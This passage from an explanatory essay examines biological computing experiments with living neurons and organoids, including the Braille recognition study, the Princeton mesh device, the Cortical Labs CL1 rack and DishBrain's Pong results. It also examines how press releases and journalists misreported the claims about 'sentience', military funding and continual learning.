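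It is easier to work out how much the cells contribute in an experiment on Braille. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, slid a touch sensor over the 26 Braille letters and converted its readings into electrical pulses for organoids at the Swiss company FinalSpark. A standard classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, then identified the letter from the organoids' spikes. It was right 61% of the time on average with one organoid and 83% with three, compared with about 4% for guessing.

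Liu and colleagues also gave the classifier the electrical pulses directly, without organoids, and it scored 82%. The pulses therefore already contained nearly everything needed to identify the letters, and the organoids preserved that information. The organoids did seem to help when the researchers added noise, with scores of 68% to 83% against 55% to 67% without them. But they added it to the classifier's input, after the organoids had responded, so the organoids did not filter it out. Part of the benefit may come from having three recordings of each letter. The organoids also received no feedback on their answers, and all the learning that the experiment measured took place in the classifier. Khajehnejad and colleagues had made the general point a year earlier that, without feedback, better scores usually reflect a better classifier.

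The Princeton device, published in *Nature Electronics* in April 2026, is more notable for its engineering. Fu and colleagues grew about 70,000 neurons through a flexible three-dimensional mesh with dozens of electrodes, which let them record and stimulate the cells from within the network. They followed the network for more than six months and tried ways to strengthen and weaken particular connections. Better access to these connections could eventually help explain how neurons learn. The team then trained an algorithm that used the device for a very simple computing task, telling apart pairs of pulse patterns that differed in position in one test and in timing in another.

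The most commercial of these projects has published the least evidence of performance. On 6 August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data-centre operator DayOne and Cortical Labs presented a rack of twenty CL1 units. The rack's 16 million neurons, a total IO+ compares to a frog's brain, sit in twenty separate dishes and do not form one network. At the launch price of about $35,000 each, the units would cost about $700,000. Chong said the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application", and named robotics and fraud detection among the uses. The partners have published no benchmark, so it is impossible to tell how much the cells contribute to performance and how much the software does. The Next Web notes that work done per watt would have to be measured to tell whether low power is an advantage or "just a small machine".

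Razi could fairly reply that none of this contradicts him, because he was talking about what the technology might eventually do and, in *create*, mainly about tasks that require flexible behaviour. Companies have spent decades and vast sums on silicon, while computers containing neurons have been on sale only since 2025. Current AI is also weakest at flexibility in the physical world, according to Olin-Ammentorp, and animals do well at it with little data. On this view, the Pong and grid results are early signs of an ability that matters more than today's scores.

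That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it makes the forecast hard to support or refute. A claim about flexible behaviour needs evidence that neurons can switch between tasks or cope with a changed one, and neither the Pong study nor the grid study tested for it. The hardware has not moved much closer to a brain either, since a CL1 holds about as many neurons as the mouse cultures that played Pong in 2022. The main changes since then are a wider range of tasks and, for Doom, more conventional AI helping the cells to play.

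## How did journalists and other scientists receive the claims?

When the Pong paper appeared in October 2022, scientists and ethicists argued mostly about the word "sentience". In July and August 2023, few journalists questioned a much bigger claim, that living neurons might overtake silicon.

### October 2022: the trouble with "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues put the word "sentience" in their title and defined it, following earlier work by Friston, as responsiveness to sensory impressions. They also set two requirements for sentient behaviour. A system must learn how it and the world affect each other, and it must work out from what it senses when to act and what the action will do. None of this requires a culture to feel anything. But their wording got firmer through the paper, and in the conclusion they wrote that the neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

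Reporters who relied on Monash University's press release got the word "sentience" without the paper's definition. In the release, the university quoted Razi as saying that the cells "exhibit sentience – by controlling the paddle to return the ball via sensing". Only someone who had read the paper would notice that "via sensing" hints at the technical meaning.

Some early coverage was careful. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh who was not involved in the work, called the research robust and "super cool" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022). But she said the results were no surprise, since networks in the brain learn in the same way. She said the dishes were "not SciFi style intelligence", only simple circuit responses. The news agency AFP quoted her in a story Medical Xpress published as *'Sentient'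 brain cells in dish learn to play video game* (2022), with the disputed word in quotation marks.

The American broadcaster NPR avoided the word. Michigan Public ran its report as *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong*. In it, Jon Hamilton asked for an outside view from Steve Potter, the neuroengineer who had worked with rat neurons years earlier. Potter found the idea of a computer with living parts exciting but described the learning as "quite rudimentary right now". He thought the system would be most useful as a research tool.

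Hamilton did let one exaggeration through. Kagan told him that anyone would be impressed by a cockroach that hit the ball "twice as often as it was missing it". A listener would assume that DishBrain played that well, but even the human cultures hit the ball only about as often as they missed it.

Steven Novella, a neurologist, was harsher two days after publication. In NeuroLogica Blog's *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), he answered "yes and no" to whether scientists had taught brain cells to play Pong. He admired the science but feared that it was getting lost in the hype, and he complained that scientists could present an incremental advance as a "new science" and the media would accept it. He may have had the press release in mind, in which Hon Weng Chong of Cortical Labs talks about creating "a new field of science".

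The release also wrongly said that nobody had previously stimulated cells on electrode arrays "in a structured and meaningful way". The *Neuron* paper itself cites closed-loop experiments from 2008, as well as Isomura's work with structured signals. In a commentary for the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, the writer repeated the error in a stronger form, saying that no lab-grown brain had been exposed to external stimuli before.

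The same writer reported that the researchers claimed to have grown the world's first "sentient" lab-grown brain, and compared it with the lab-grown "brains" of 2013. The 2013 "brains" were organoids, whereas DishBrain's cells grew in a flat layer. The press release was again confusing, because in it Friston called the cultures "mini brains", a common nickname for organoids.

Reporters were already inclined to interpret "sentience" as "consciousness". *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* found that artificial consciousness was the most common issue in media discussion of organoids, at 61%, followed by the moral consideration that organoids might deserve, at 39%. The paper described consciousness in organoids as technically impossible at that stage.

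Kagan defended the word to reporters, saying "We could find no better term". He explained that the device takes in information, processes it and responds in real time. Others preferred "thinking system", which is about as strong a claim. *Brain Cells, Slime Mould, and Sentience Semantics*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, mentions both terms and objects that Kagan's description would also fit many AI programs and slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain. When scientists laid out food to match a map of a large urban area, slime mould roughly recreated the area's transport network.

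The blog's larger point is moral. Many philosophers tie a being's moral status to phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. Only such a being can suffer. British law uses "sentience" in roughly this sense in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which protects vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives. If "sentience" also covers the mere processing of signals, people can no longer tell from the word whether anyone's suffering is at stake. The post concludes that although DishBrain played Pong, "we have no reason to believe that it enjoyed doing so".

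### The letters in *Neuron*

The journal published the formal challenge on 1 March 2023, a letter titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Monosov and Procyk wrote the letter, and the other 28 signatories commented on the text.

Josepine Fernow, who manages science communication at a Swedish research ethics centre, summarised the letter on The Ethics Blog. The signatories thought that words such as "intelligent" and "sentient" misrepresented what the cells had done. They also accused the DishBrain team of overselling the work's value to medicine and society. They argued that journalists tend to repeat claims from abstracts and statements of significance, which scientists then amplify in interviews. Kagan's remark about a cockroach is a fair example of this amplification. The signatories cited Jevin West and Carl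 Bergstrom, who hold that exaggeration misleads researchers as well as the public and distorts which papers researchers cite.

All ten DishBrain authors signed the reply in the same issue, with Razi's name second. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) denied seeking "media buzz". They said they meant their use of "sentience" to be "deflationary", tying a grand term to something scientists can test. Writers on the free energy principle already use "surprise" and "belief" as technical terms in the same way. The team had posted a preprint in 2021 and added a clear definition of sentience after comments from other scientists. They also said their use of "intelligence" agreed with many of the definitions in a collection of at least 71.

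This is a good answer to the charge that the authors did not know what they meant, but it does much less to show that "sentience" was a wise choice of word. Most people saw it in a headline, without a definition, and couldn't know which of its 71 definitions the authors meant.

Responding to concerns about hype, Kagan and colleagues said that they had promised no cures, briefed experienced science reporters and presented complex applications as future work. This defence fits the paper better than it fits the publicity, which included Razi's remark about harnessing biological intelligence. But the paper is also bold in places, and its introduction suggested that a general form of synthetic biological intelligence might "theoretically" arrive before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task), because biological systems are inherently efficient.

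The reply also reports an analysis in which fewer than 9% of responses to the work were negative, some of them from people worried about "zombies". This is weak evidence against the critics' view that the authors had oversold the research, because overselling it would also be expected to produce favorable responses.

They conceded one criticism, that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics named, and attributed the omission to lack of space. They agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debate, and said they had already discussed "sentience" with independent ethicists. As an example, they cited *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022), which Kagan had written with ethicists seven months before the *Neuron* paper came out. They proposed that future papers carry glossaries and that the field agree on standard terms.

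A glossary would help other scientists, but few readers of a press release would ever see it. Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles made a related objection in a third letter that Fernow describes. They doubted that a word can keep a technical meaning in a culture that already uses it differently, and asked whether it is acceptable for scientists to address only their peers. Fernow adds that neuroscience may still change how people understand sentience, so it could be too early to define the word in a narrow technical sense.

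The critics have the better case on public communication. One sentence in the release explaining that "sentience" here meant responding to signals and implied no feeling would have prevented much of the confusion. The word was still in use in October 2023, when *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023), which discusses the ethics of DishBrain, appeared with "Silicon Sentience" in its subtitle.

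### July and August 2023: the grant announcement

By then Razi had become the public face of the project. Monash sent newsrooms a version of its grant announcement that quoted only him. A fuller version on the university's website also quoted Kagan.

Six articles give a good idea of how journalists covered the grant. Musto reported it for Fox News, and Tangermann did so for the technology site Futurism in *Scientists Working on Merging AI With Human Brain Cells*. Two other technology sites, Tom's Hardware and Tech.co, published *DishBrain Mixes Human and Mouse Brain Cells With AI, Receives Military Funding* and *A Research Team Plans to Merge AI with Human Brain Cells*. The conservative American outlet Blaze Media published *Intelligence agency funding research to merge AI with human brain cells*. Of the six, only the engineers' magazine *create* interviewed Razi itself.

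| Outlet | Razi's claim that neurons may surpass silicon | Named outside expert | What the writer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (Musto) | Quoted | None | Credits Razi with Monash's own wording about AI's limits |
| Futurism (Tangermann) | Quoted, and used as the subheading | None | Calls the team's claims "bold" |
| Tom's Hardware | Paraphrased | None | Sentience, killer drones |
| Tech.co | Quoted | None | Fears of uncontrollable machines |
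| Blaze Media | Quoted | None | A CIA-linked investment in Cortical Labs |
| *create* | Paraphrased, with emphasis on flexible tasks | Simon Longstaff, on ethics | Continual learning as an achievement |

All six writers repeated Razi's prediction, four of them by quoting him. None asked an independent scientist whether it was plausible, and none compared it with any test of neurons against silicon. Tangermann came closest to expressing doubt, writing that the project would "likely take quite some time to complete".

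The reception differed from that of October 2022 partly because reporters had less to work with. In 2022 they had a paper to read and a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, while the grant announcement contained no results. But a reporter could have traced the prediction to the 2022 paper's introduction, where Kagan and colleagues had already imagined platforms that "surpass the performance of existing purely silicon hardware". Razi's quotation repeats this almost word for word, with "may eventually" in front. The prediction began as speculation about where the field might go, and the DishBrain experiment did not test it.

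### Where the errors came from

Several of the mistakes began with Monash. The university published its announcement under two titles. One mentioned "prestigious grant funding", and the other was *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding* (2023). Newsrooms received the second through the distribution service Medianet, where it was filed under "Defence", although the word "defence" does not appear in the text below the title. The Australian military magazine CONTACT then published *Defence funds study to merge human brains and AI chips*. Tech.co's writer wrongly said the grant scheme was part of the Department of Defence.

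Reporters then changed "defence" to "military" on their own. Tom's Hardware did so in its headline, as did BGR in *New AI chip that uses human brain tissue just got military funding* (2023). Blaze Media's term, "intelligence agency", was more accurate. Blaze also repeated a TechCrunch report from that April that In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, had joined a US$10 million funding round for Cortical Labs. That money went to the company, not to Razi's grant. None of the other five articles mentioned the funding round.

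Monash and *create* share the blame for the most misleading sentence about learning. Monash's release opens by describing research into growing brain cells on chips "with new continual learning capabilities", which could mean either the aim of the research or something the cells could already do. The writer for *create* took it the second way and wrote that the researchers had "unlocked a way" to give DishBrain "continual learning capabilities that current AI lacks". The grant was for studying how such learning works, and Razi says later in the *create* article that nobody fully knows.

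Tangermann made a smaller error of the same kind. Razi had said that future machines would *need* to learn throughout their lifetimes, but Tangermann wrote in Futurism that Razi's technology could let them do so. BGR's writer went further and described brain cells as already making AI chips "faster and stronger than ever".

Tom's Hardware explained the experiment incorrectly, and the error didn't come from Monash. Its writer, Francisco Pires, said the cells learned because unpredictable bursts took more energy to cope with, so hitting the ball improved their chances of survival. This confuses physical energy with Friston's free energy, which isn't measured in joules. Pires also described the chip as a mix of human and mouse cells. The team tested them in separate cultures, though the 2022 release mentions both kinds in one sentence and doesn't make the separation clear.

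The talk of catastrophe also came from reporters. Monash's announcement mentions no dangers. Pires brought up the "existential risks posed by AI" and imagined a drone that decides to kill its human handler. Tech.co's writer cited an open letter about increasingly powerful AI models from that March, in which more than a thousand technology figures and others called for a pause on AI stronger than GPT-4. The writer then discussed machines that people might be unable to control, but told readers that ethical quandaries were unlikely to come "jumping out of the petri dish tomorrow". Australian campaigners were raising similar fears at around the same time, but Australians For AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* is about AI in general and never mentions brain cells.

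### Longstaff's questions

In 2023, Simon Longstaff of the Ethics Centre told *create* that at "the science fiction end" the technology might reach some form of sentience. He also raised questions about pain and about benefits to donors. He asked whether anyone understood the gradations involved and how researchers would avoid crossing an ethical line by small steps. He thought governments were still catching up on AI regulation, and he wanted ethics to guide the field "without stifling innovation".

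Ten months after Razi said that the cells were exhibiting sentience, Longstaff used the word for something that might happen in the future. Both statements can be true, because Razi and Longstaff meant different things by the word, but an engineer who read both could not have known that.

His question about donors doesn't depend on what the cells can feel. The human cells that played Pong came from newborns, who could not have consented. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article asked whose brain cells the team had used, which Pires had not explained. Cortical Labs has since begun selling computers that contain human neurons, so who should share in the proceeds is now a practical question.
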